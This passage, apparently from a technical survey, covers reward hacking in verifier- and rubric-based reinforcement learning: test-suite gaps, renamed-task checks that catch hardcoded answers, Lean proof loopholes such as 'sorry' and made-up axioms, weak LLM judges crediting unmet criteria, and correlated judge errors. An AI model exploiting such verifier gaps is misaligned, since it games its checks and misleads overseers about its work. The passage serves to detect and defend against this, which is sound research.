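Larger programs tended to have larger gaps. According to the paper's main text, the 90th percentile of the gap rises by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the reference program's length. The abstract gives 28 points and applies the figure to the gap in general. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. But the fit has an R² of 0.21, so length accounts for about a fifth of the variation.

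Zhao and colleagues suggest that the number of ways features can interact grows much faster than the number of features. Ten features form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. Their test counts also suggest a simpler reason. The longest tasks average 45,600 lines and the shortest 5,100, but they have almost the same average number of visible tests (54 and 53), so each visible test on a long task has to cover about nine times as much code.

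### Whether every gap is hacking

Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two pass rates the "reward hacking gap" and treat any positive value as evidence that the agent gamed the visible tests. Several of their results make that interpretation hard to accept.

All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, but the weaker ones passed far fewer of the withheld tests, so their gaps were larger. Building features that work together is harder than building them one at a time, so a model that tries honestly but lacks the skill will also show a large gap. This pattern is therefore what one would expect if no model were hacking, though it doesn't rule out hacking, since a weak model may have more need of shortcuts.

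Zhao and colleagues also read a sample of the programs. They found few deliberate exploits and many failures to combine features. They say the agent that wrote the database with separate handlers was not deliberately hacking.

Code can score much lower on withheld tests than on visible ones simply because the withheld tests cover more. The best evidence is a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. Its developers used a different collection of tests and never optimised it against SpecBench, yet it passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the withheld ones. Most of the failures came from invalid programs that the compiler accepted when it should have reported an error, such as one that passes three arguments to a function with two parameters. Zhao and colleagues interpret the 14.5-point gap as hacking of the compiler's original tests, which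 contained only valid programs, but optimisation against SpecBench's visible tests cannot have caused it.

If agents fail only because nothing rewards them for making features work together, adding combination tests to the visible set should close the gap. On one database task, adding them cut the gap from 35 points to 9. On the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed, which suggests that those combinations were hard to build.

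The combination tests are useful whatever causes the gap, because they reject programs that don't meet the specification. The gap measures how far the visible score overstates the program's quality. To attribute the gap to verifier overfitting, one also needs to know how large it was before training.

In an earlier version of the same work, agents optimised the speed of GPU kernels, small programs that each perform one operation inside a neural network. The visible score was the kernel's speed in isolation, and the withheld score was the training speed of a whole model that used it. In 73.8% of cases the kernel got faster but the training did not. Some of these kernels may have exploited the isolated test, for example by working well only for certain input sizes. But testing a part inside the whole system, though realistic, can also miss real improvements to the part. If a kernel takes up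 2% of training time, making it 1.5 times as fast shortens training by only 0.7%, which can easily disappear in measurement noise.

### Renaming things that should not matter

Some wrong responses depend on details irrelevant to the task, such as the names of objects. A verifier can expose these responses by changing those details and judging the same response again. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) call their version isomorphic perturbation testing, where "isomorphic" means that the structure is the same but the names are different.

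In their tasks, a model sees descriptions of several trains and has to write a general rule, as a short logic program, for which of them go east. With only two trains, a task and its renamed copy might look like this:

| | Original | Renamed |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | train0 has a red car, train1 has a blue car | t1 has a red car, t2 has a blue car |
| Directions | train0 goes east, train1 goes west | t1 goes east, t2 goes west |
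| Response: "A train goes east if it has a red car" | Passes | Passes |
| Response: "train0 goes east, train1 goes west" | Passes | Fails |

The ordinary check tests only whether the response gives each train the right direction, so it accepts both responses. Helff and colleagues run the response a second time on a renamed version of the task, which the model is not given. The trains and cars have new names, but attributes such as colour stay the same. A rule about attributes gives the same result under any names, so the second check cannot reject a correct one. It also needs no extra labels and takes almost no extra compute. A response that passes the original check but fails the renamed one counts as a shortcut.

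Some shortcuts were less obvious than the list in the table. GPT-5 once wrote output in the form of a rule, but its conditions named particular cars one after another. A person skimming the output could have mistaken it for a real rule.

The benchmark has 1,000 tasks in four levels of difficulty. GPT-5 nano, a small model, produced 368 shortcuts, GPT-5 mini produced 83 at its highest reasoning effort, and GPT-5 produced 4. On the 250 hardest tasks, GPT-5 nano found a real rule for 3% and used a shortcut on 184 (74%). The ordinary check alone would have given it about 77% and wrongly ranked it above GPT-5, which solved 50% and used one shortcut.

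Helff and colleagues found no shortcuts in models that they classed as trained without RLVR, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and conclude that the behaviour is specific to RLVR. However, they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models. Many reasoning models also have no shortcuts on AIML-TUDA's *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*, which covers more models. These include GPT-5.4 Mini, GLM-4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash, although o3-mini has 140 shortcuts. RLVR may teach this shortcut only when the training verifier rewards something like it.

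The paper also reports that more reasoning leads to more shortcuts. This holds for GPT-5 mini, whose shortcut count rose from 0 at low reasoning effort to 32 at medium and 83 at high. On the leaderboard, the counts for GPT-5 nano (70, 368 and 325) and GPT-OSS 120B (4, 57 and 11) rose from low to medium effort but fell at high effort.

To test whether the verifier can cause the behaviour, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, rewarding one with the ordinary check and the other with the renamed check. In the run rewarded with the ordinary check, the scores under the two checks rose together until about step 250. The ordinary score then kept climbing while the renamed score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. In the run rewarded with the renamed check, the two scores stayed together throughout.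 This is direct evidence that the weaker check caused the shortcuts, though it comes from one run of each kind on one model.

The second run used the renamed check as its reward, so the near-zero gap there is weak evidence about other shortcuts. A model could pass under any renaming by listing the full attributes of each eastbound train, joined with "or", without stating a general pattern. Catching this would require either testing the rule on new trains or limiting its length, which would be justified because the task is to give a minimal rule.

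The same approach works for ordinary code, even without known answers, but it matters which change is made to the input. Suppose the faulty median function returns the upper of the two middle elements when the list has even length. Shuffling the list should not affect the median, and adding 10 to every number should raise it by 10. The function passes both tests. Reversing the sign of every number should reverse the sign of the median, but the function fails this test. It returns 3 for 1, 2, 3 and 4, and −2 instead of −3 for −1, −2, −3 and −4.

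### Answers and derivations in mathematics

In mathematics, comparing the final answer with a known one takes little compute and is fairly reliable, but a solution with flawed reasoning still passes if its final answer is correct.

For example, a problem might ask how many regions a circle is divided into when straight lines join every pair of points marked on it and no three lines cross at one point inside. With one, two, three and four points, there are 1, 2, 4 and 8 regions. A response that says the number always doubles will correctly answer 16 for five points, but it will answer 32 for six, when the true number is 31. Asking about six points, which amounts to testing more inputs, can catch the mistake. So can reading the solution for five points and noticing that it gives no reason for the doubling.

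Grading the derivation as well as the answer adds more when the answer is easy to guess. Suppose a policy can solve 40% of a set of yes-or-no questions and guesses on the rest. An answer check will accept about 70% of its responses, while a perfect grader of full solutions would accept 40%. If the answers are instead whole numbers from 0 to 999, blind guessing adds less than a tenth of a percentage point. Guessing from a pattern can add much more, as the circle example shows, and the habit carries over from one problem to another.

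Grading the derivation can break the rule against new requirements. If the prompt asked only for a number, a correct number with a thin explanation meets the specification, and rejecting it makes the check harsher without making it stricter. The prompt should therefore ask for a justified solution in both training and evaluation. The grading should also be simple, for example accepting a solution only if the answer is right and no step is invalid. Competition-style partial marks would give credit to responses with wrong answers and make the difference between the two scores harder to interpret.

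Final-answer checkers also reject correct answers written in an unexpected form. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) audited four widely used RLVR checkers over 307,420 verdicts. Xin rewrote answers without changing their mathematical meaning, so any rejection of a rewritten correct answer was certainly an error, and no human had to judge it. These false rejections can hide false acceptances. If a checker wrongly accepts 10% of all responses and wrongly rejects another 10%, its score equals the true one. Grading the derivations of accepted responses separately keeps the two kinds of error from cancelling out.

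The main obstacle is that few people can grade advanced mathematics, and grading a solution takes them much longer than comparing two numbers. A language model can grade more solutions, but it may miss the same gaps in an argument as the policy does, or give higher grades to solutions written in a confident style.

### Re-checking formal proofs

A proof checker removes most of this uncertainty. Lean, a widely used one, is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. Most Lean proofs consist of tactics, commands that construct parts of the argument automatically. Tactics can be complicated and contain bugs, but a small program called the kernel checks every step of the detailed proof they produce, so in principle one needs to trust only the kernel.

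A training verifier that only compiles a Lean file and looks for error messages can accept a file that doesn't prove the theorem. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing proof and issues only a warning. A file can declare a new axiom, even the claim it was supposed to prove, and then cite it. It can also contain commands that change how Lean reads the theorem's text, or that add a result without sending it to the kernel. None of these necessarily produces an error message.

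An independent re-check closes these gaps by working from the compiled result instead of the messages:

- It sends every definition and theorem through a kernel again, in a fresh process that the policy's code cannot influence.
- It lists every axiom on which the theorem depends and rejects any beyond the three that ordinary Lean mathematics uses. A missing proof shows up here, because Lean records "sorry" as an axiom.
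- It compares the statement that the file proves with a trusted copy that the policy could not edit.

Protecting against a bug in the kernel requires a second kernel that other people wrote separately, since running the same one twice doesn't help. These checks take little effort compared with human grading, and they add no new requirement because a proof that depends on a made-up axiom does not prove the theorem.

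However, no kernel can check whether the formal statement expresses the intended problem. Suppose the problem says that x is positive and x² = 2, and asks for a proof that x is less than 3/2. If the Lean translation declares x to be a whole number, the conditions contradict each other, because no whole number has a square of 2. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean would accept a proof that x is less than 3/2, or that x is 17. A policy trained on many faulty translations could learn to look for such contradictions first, and every kernel would accept the resulting proofs.

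Less obvious mismatches happen in practice. The mathematician Terence Tao has described one involving Erdős Problem 124, which concerns writing large whole numbers as sums of powers. Paul Erdős posed the problem in three papers, but in two of them he left out a key condition, which made it an easy consequence of a known result. Nobody noticed until late 2025, when Aristotle, a theorem prover from the company Harmonic, found a proof of the easier version and wrote it in Lean. The proof was valid, but it did not settle the harder version. Re-checking it could not have revealed the difference, because the mistake was in the statement chosen for proof.

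A stricter check for formal proofs therefore has to cover the statement as well as the proof. A developer can run a prover on the conditions alone and discard the task if the prover derives a contradiction. This would catch the whole-number example but not Problem 124, whose conditions are consistent. Catching that one requires a person to compare the formal statement with the original source, though only once per task rather than for every response.

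### Tests and maintainers' review

Human reviewers can check parts of the specification that no test covers, but they also apply their own standards and often disagree. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) gives an idea of both the benefit and the weakness. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. An automated grader runs tests on each proposed patch, though some of those tests are flawed.

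METR recruited four people who maintain three of the projects and asked them to review 296 patches by five AI models, covering 95 issues. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know who or what had written each patch, and decided whether they would merge it or request changes. They also reviewed 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them.

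On average, the models' score under the automated grader was 34.9 percentage points higher than the share of issues for which a maintainer would merge the patch. METR then divided the maintainers' acceptance rates by 68%, so that a model whose patches were accepted as often as the human-written ones would score 100%. This reduced the difference to 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. These differences imply averages of about 58% under the automated grader and 23% with the maintainers, or 33% after the adjustment.

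False acceptance by the tests explains only part of that difference. Maintainers rejected patches mainly because they did not fix the issue, broke other code, or were of poor quality, for example because they were too long or ignored the project's conventions. A patch that doesn't fix the issue is clearly wrong, but a clumsy patch that works may still do everything the prompt asked for, in which case the maintainer is applying a stricter standard than the specification. The adjustment only partly corrects for this, because it assumes that maintainers are equally demanding about code from people and from models. METR also stresses that the models had a single attempt, while a human programmer can usually revise a patch after a review.

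Fussiness about details does not seem to be the main explanation. METR also used a looser criterion, which counted a patch as successful if the maintainer judged it to be at least 80% of the way to mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, but the models' adjusted scores were still only about half of their test scores.

The difference between the two scores also seemed to grow by 9.6 points a year, but the standard error was 5.5. When METR kept only the models that were the best available when released, the estimate fell to 4.1 with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and METR notes that later models might do better.

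METR saved money by having maintainers review mainly patches that passed the tests and counting the rest as failures. To check this, it had them review 31 failed patches, covering 27 issues. The tests had rejected a valid patch on only one of those issues, and correcting for this hardly changed the results. The comparison also improved on METR's *Research Update* (2025), in which its own staff reviewed a model's work on 18 tasks.

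Reviewers also let faults through. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) tracked 6,774 code changes by AI agents accepted by open-source projects, along with 5,044 changes by people in the same projects over the same period. The odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' changes. A maintainer's acceptance therefore can't be trusted as a label on its own, and its errors may depend on who wrote the code.

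Writing down reviewers' demands in advance can keep the benefit of review without its hidden standards. *SWE-Gate* (Li, 2026) turned real code-review comments into explicit constraints on 303 repair tasks, with separate tests for the constraints and for the code's function. A repair that breaks a constraint therefore fails the task as stated. Four models produced 644 repairs that passed the functional tests, and 221 of them (34%) broke a constraint.

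## Choosing a stricter check for answers graded by language models

Some answers can't be checked by a program. A question about a medical symptom, for example, has many good answers, so the developer writes a rubric listing what a good answer should contain, and a language model, called a judge, checks each response against it. The judge can misread the rubric, and the rubric can leave out something important. A more accurate judge can catch misreadings, but catching omissions requires a check that doesn't depend on the rubric.

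### How a rubric becomes a reward

Every criterion in a rubric has a weight. The judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion, and the reward is the total weight of those met divided by the total weight of all of them. Some rubrics also list faults, and a response earns a fault's weight by avoiding it. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), an early source for the method, a language model writes the rubric from the question and a reference answer, and labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall.

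Suppose someone asks how to treat a small burn, and the policy answers once at each of two successive checkpoints. The last column shows the verdicts of three other judges, which do not supply any reward.

| Criterion | Weight | Training judge, earlier answer | Training judge, later answer | Other judges accepting the later answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says to cool the burn under running water for 20 minutes | 5 | Yes | Yes | 2 of 3 |
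| Warns against both ice and butter | 4 | No | Yes | 0 of 3 |
| Says which burns need a doctor | 3 | No | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Recommends a clean, loose covering | 2 | No | Yes | 1 of 3 |
| Explains why blisters should stay unbroken | 1 | No | No | 0 of 3 |

The weights add up to 15, so the reward rises from 5/15 (33%) to 14/15 (93%).

### Three judges that never supply a reward

The most detailed study of this set-up is *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 science questions. In each field, GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward in one run and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in another. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the same responses on the same rubrics, but its scores were not used in training. Any difference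 between the two scores therefore comes from how the judges apply the criteria.

On the untrained model's responses, GPT-4o-mini matched the panel's majority on 83% of medical verdicts and 76% of science verdicts. GPT-OSS-120B matched it on 92% in both fields.

Mahmoud and colleagues defined an exploitation rate to find out what the model was learning in training. At checkpoints 25 training steps apart, they took the newly credited criteria, which the training judge accepted but had rejected at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel judges reject. In the burn example, the newly credited criteria have weights of 4, 3 and 2. The only one that all three judges reject is the criterion about ice and butter, which has a weight of 4, so the rate is 4/9, or 44%.

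With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. For Qwen models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

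The exploitation rate can rise even if the policy exploits the judge no more than before. The policy writes a new response at every checkpoint, so some verdicts switch from no to yes by chance, and these switches make up a larger share of the new credits when real improvement slows. The scores are better evidence. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and had slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising. Training with the weak judge therefore improved the policy, but only in the first half of the run.

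An outside benchmark showed the same reversal. HealthBench consists of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade responses to 1,000 of them. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The paper's text reports a loss of 25% of the earlier gain, but the scores in its table give 19%. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B finished at 0.316, close to its peak. Each configuration ran only once, so some of the difference may be chance.

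The panel also disagrees with human experts on some criteria. Medical and science experts labelled about 3,200 criteria in each field, and the researchers compared each judge's verdicts with theirs using macro-F1, which weights passes and failures equally and is 100 when every verdict matches. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, GPT-OSS-120B scored just over 80 in both fields, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. GPT-OSS-120B therefore agreed with the experts about as well as the panel did, and the panel's unanimous rejections did no better. This test gives no reason to side with the panel when it disagrees with GPT-OSS-120B, and some of the 15% to 28% may be the panel's mistakes.

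A single stronger judge can also reveal the divergence. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the reward, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same responses every 20 steps. On the hardest HealthBench questions, the model's score from Claude peaked at 31.2% at step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%. On science questions, its score from Claude fell 22 points from its peak. Claude cost 20 times as much per token, so the researchers used it only at these checkpoints.

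Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in either judge can't explain these curves, because it would shift a whole curve up or down without making one fall as the other rises. They acknowledge that a held-out judge whose errors change with the policy could produce the same pattern. For example, a judge biased against long answers would give lower scores as answers got longer, whether or not they got worse.

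### How judges misread criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion that the whole panel rejected. They had GPT-5.4 describe why each error happened, and grouped the descriptions into three kinds, illustrated here with the burn rubric:

- Partial satisfaction (36.0%): the answer warns against ice but not butter, and the judge accepts it as a warning against both.
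- Reading in what is not there (34.6%): the answer says that serious burns are dangerous, and the judge infers advice to see a doctor.
- Loose matching (29.4%): the answer says to keep the burn cool, and the judge accepts this in place of 20 minutes under running water.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training or between the two fields. A stronger judge therefore seems to make errors on the same kinds of criteria, only less often. Rewording the rubric for the held-out judge may help as much as replacing the judge. Without adding to what the answer must contain, the developer can split a criterion about ice and butter into two and require the judge to quote the sentence that satisfies each.

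### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

Running three frontier models on every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a signal that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric into the policy's instructions and sampled ten responses to each question. They calculated the probability the policy assigns to each response with and without the rubric in its instructions. The "self-internalization gap" is the average log-probability per token without the rubric minus the average with it. If the averages are −1.1 and −0.8, the gap is −0.3. The gap approaches zero as the policy learns to write the same responses without being given the rubric.

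In each of the four runs, the correlation between this gap and the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. Any two curves that rise together early in training will correlate, so the timing of the peaks is more convincing. The gap and the panel's score peaked within 100 steps of each other in every run, whereas the training judge's score was highest at or near the end. A developer could use the gap to help decide when to stop training.

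The method works because the policy follows a rubric well when given one. With the medical criteria in its instructions, even the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel, about twice the best score that training with GPT-4o-mini achieved without them. But the gap only measures how close the policy has come to following the rubric, so it can't reveal flaws in the rubric.

### What the rubric leaves out

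A stricter grader using the same rubric can't detect problems the rubric omits. The burn rubric doesn't penalise false statements, so an answer that meets all five criteria and adds three false claims would get full marks even from a perfect grader.

To look for such omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the untrained base model on 500 questions. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without it, the same three judges preferred the base model on 78.4%. They also rated both models from 1 to 7:

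| Quality, judged without the rubric | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

A possible reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, while less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. Listing every way an answer could mislead is much harder than listing what it should mention. During training, the average response grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, and the number of incorrect claims also rose. The researchers present this as a correlation because they did not test rubrics with more penalties.

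A better training judge reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and by 0.95 after training with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

The second comparison was slightly less neutral than "rubric-free" suggests. The instructions named the first five qualities in the table, told the judges to count false claims, and said that a short, accurate answer should beat a long list with several errors. They amount to a second, more general rubric that penalises the habits training encouraged. Most people would want medical advice judged this way, but the size of the reversal depends partly on this wording. It also depends on the questions. On HealthBench, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, and the judges preferred the base model on 57% of the questions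 with a clear winner.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal by keeping the same judge and changing the criteria. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on criteria of the kind used in training and on general criteria written by physicians and not used in training. The score on the training-style criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while the score on the physicians' criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a parent wrote that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the answer should not bury the referral to a doctor in a long text.

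The paper disagrees with Mahmoud and colleagues about the cause. It attributes the loss to the weighted sum, which lets a response make up for missing the crucial advice by meeting several easy criteria. Grouping the same criteria and giving credit only for complete groups recovered a third of the loss, while shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none. The full method, which also specifies a failure that voids each group, reached 36.8, well below the untrained model's 54.1. The sum clearly causes some of the loss, but most of the loss remains, so missing criteria may well account for part of it.

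Judges without a rubric can also contradict each other. For the science model in the same paper, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained version in 1.2% of comparisons, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90.3%. A developer who used only one of them would have concluded that training had clearly succeeded or clearly failed, depending on the judge. In medicine, both judges preferred the untrained version, in 65.7% and 93.6% of comparisons respectively.

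Removing the rubric has little effect on how judges rank ordinary answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranked medical answers from several models with and without a set of five general criteria, and the two rankings agreed on 91.5% of pairs. In the comparison by Mahmoud and colleagues, the verdicts with and without the rubric agreed on only 28% of the questions with a clear winner. The rubrics were different, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the contrast is what one would expect if, after optimisation against a rubric, meeting its criteria no longer indicates a good answer. A developer who tests a rubric only on ordinary answers could easily miss this problem.

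### What to change in the held-out check

The choice depends on which error the developer suspects. Changing only the judge isolates misreadings, because the criteria stay the same. Changing only the criteria isolates omissions, at least those that the new criteria cover. Changing both can catch both kinds of error, but a gap in scores then doesn't show which part of the reward needs repair. Running one strong judge twice on the same responses, once with the training rubric and once without, is probably the informative design that needs the least compute.

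A reference answer can help a judge grade without a rubric. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) gave two judges the question, a correct answer and the policy's answer, but not the training rubric, and asked for a rating from 1 to 10. Both rated every rubric-trained run above the run rewarded only for how well it retrieved source documents. The paper claims that reward hacking could not have produced this gain. That claim is too strong, because a habit such as confident phrasing might raise the scores from the training judge and both of the others.

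In side-by-side comparisons, the judge should see each pair in both orders, as in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges it tested, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers were swapped.

Human experts can notice faults that no rubric mentions and no model was trained to find, but few developers can afford to have them read every answer. Their time is best spent where the automated checks disagree. In the medical comparison above, the verdicts with and without the rubric were opposite on 312 of 432 questions. Having physicians review the answers to even 50 of these would help show which verdict to trust. The sample should also include some questions where the checks agree, because the judges may make the same mistake.

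### How far model families share errors

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Any bias two judges share cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other, so the gap between their scores can't reveal it.

Using a judge from another company is the usual precaution, but recent evidence suggests that it gives limited protection. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how little a large panel can add. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the majority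 of 100 human annotators. With k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Here ρ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2. However many judges one adds at this correlation, the value never exceeds 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When they agreed unanimously, they were right 90.9% of the time. The best single judge did about as well as the panel on this dataset and better on two others.

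Kohli deliberately included many ambiguous items, on which people also disagree. The corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.8, so they share errors too, though much less than the models do.

The newest models are more accurate judges, but their errors are no more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses with known preferences. Each was right on 91% to 93% of pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two judges are each wrong on 8% of pairs, independent errors would coincide on 0.64% of pairs. At 7.7 times that rate, they coincide on about 5%, so each judge shares more than half of its errors with the other. Frontier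 models from different companies had about as much in common (0.42) as Gemini models did with one another (0.40).

Frontier models and small open models shared far fewer errors, with a correlation of 0.07. Adding five open models to six frontier ones raised the panel's effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority vote of this mixed panel was right on only 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

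For a held-out check, the most important correlation is between the training judge and the judges that evaluate the result. The low figure for mixed pairs suggests that a frontier panel is a reasonable check on a policy trained with a small, cheap judge. As the training judge approaches the frontier, the panel is more likely to share its remaining errors. The exploitation rate under GPT-OSS-120B could therefore be low partly because the panel makes some of the same errors. All these correlations come from ordinary responses, and a policy trained for thousands of updates to maximize reward may trigger the shared errors more often.

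A model that supplied the training judge's labels is a bad choice of held-out judge, even if the two come from different families. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained small judges to imitate GPT-OSS-120B, used them as the reward, and evaluated the policies with GPT-OSS-120B itself. When the small judges gave a score immediately, the evaluation exposed the usual reward hacking. When they had also learned from GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning, the policies learned to write poor answers that both the small judge and GPT-OSS-120B rated highly. One of these policies also beat much stronger models on a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1.

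A judge related to the training judge can also make the damage look smaller. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, scores on the physicians' criteria fell less when the judge was a model from the training judge's family than when it was DeepSeek-V4-Pro. After training, the related judge accepted answers that DeepSeek rejected on nearly half of those criteria, up from about a quarter before.

Judges may also favour responses from models in their own family. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, judges placed answers from their own family 1.27 positions higher than other judges placed the same answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that most judges give their own family too much credit even on yes-or-no criteria, although two Llama judges did the opposite on HealthBench. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found no clear sign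 of favouritism when judges followed a rubric, but it tested only one model from each of two families. It is easy to reduce this risk by choosing held-out judges from outside the policy's family, although constant favouritism would affect the scores before and after training equally and so would not alter the change between them.

### Unanimity or majority

Judges differ in strictness, so the rule for combining their verdicts can matter as much as the choice of judges. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), which tests how well models understand office documents, Claude accepted 63.5% of the individual claims in responses, GPT-5.4 accepted 53.6% and Gemini 41.7%. Requiring all three judges to accept a claim would therefore pass at most 41.7% of claims, while requiring only one would pass at least 63.5%.

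Mahmoud and colleagues required unanimity for both the panel's score and the exploitation rate, which lowers both. A criterion counted toward the panel's score only if all three judges accepted it. In the burn example, only the advice about seeing a doctor counts under this rule, so the score is 3/15 (20%). Under a majority rule, the cooling advice would also count, and the score would be 8/15 (53%). For the exploitation rate, a new credit counted as wrong only if all three judges rejected it. Under a majority rule, the rate would be 6/9 (67%) instead of 44%. The gap between the training judge's score and the panel's may therefore be too large, while the exploitation rate is probably an underestimate.

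The better rule for a held-out check depends on which mistake would do more harm. Requiring every judge to reject an answer gives stronger grounds for calling a particular credit false, although Kohli's results show that even unanimous judges are often wrong. A majority vote balances strict judges against lenient ones and is a sensible default for the overall score. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) proposes letting a minority of judges veto an output that the majority accepts, because judges recognise good outputs much better than bad ones. This catches more bad answers but also rejects more good ones, and it still fails when every judge misses the fault.

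For factual claims, a different source of evidence may help more than another vote. *JuryProbe* (2026) estimates when a panel is likely to accept a false claim unanimously and sends those cases to a judge that can check the claim against evidence.

### The same proposal for robots

The held-out panel that Wan and colleagues propose for robots would consist of verifiers that evaluate whole sequences of movement. Besides the rejection rate from the first section, they suggest reporting a transfer ratio, which is the gain under the panel divided by the gain under the training verifier. A ratio of 1 means the whole gain also appears under the panel, 0 means none of it does, and a negative ratio means the panel's score fell while the reward rose. In the first section's example with 1,000 responses, the score rose by 27 points under the training verifier and by 2 under the perfect check, so the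 ratio would be 0.07. They also advise reporting both gains, because the ratio becomes unstable when the training verifier's gain is small.

The survey, which covers work up to early July 2026, found no trial of this on a robot, although the necessary simulators and training set-ups are already public. Wan and colleagues expect a policy that has only learned to satisfy its training verifier to fail the panel. The results on shared errors make this doubtful if every panel member is a vision-language model judging the same video. In robotics, unlike in medical advice, a simulator records where every object is, so a panel could include a rule that checks those positions directly. The rule would not pass an object that only looks as if it is in the right place.

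## Testing the held-out verifier before relying on it

A held-out verifier makes mistakes too, and a developer needs to know roughly how many before reading anything into its score. The test has five steps:

1. Collect responses to tasks like those in the evaluation and give each a trusted label, meaning a verdict from careful human review or an exact procedure.
2. Include responses from policies that have already had heavy training against a verifier.
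3. Run the held-out verifier on all of them and count false acceptances and false rejections separately.
4. Attack the verifier with wrong responses designed to pass and with correct responses in unusual forms.
5. Repeat the count on the final policy's responses after training.

The second step is easy to skip because no trained policy exists to sample from before the main run. A short pilot run against the training verifier can produce one. Without the pilot, the sample contains only the mistakes of an untrained model.

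### How many labels to collect

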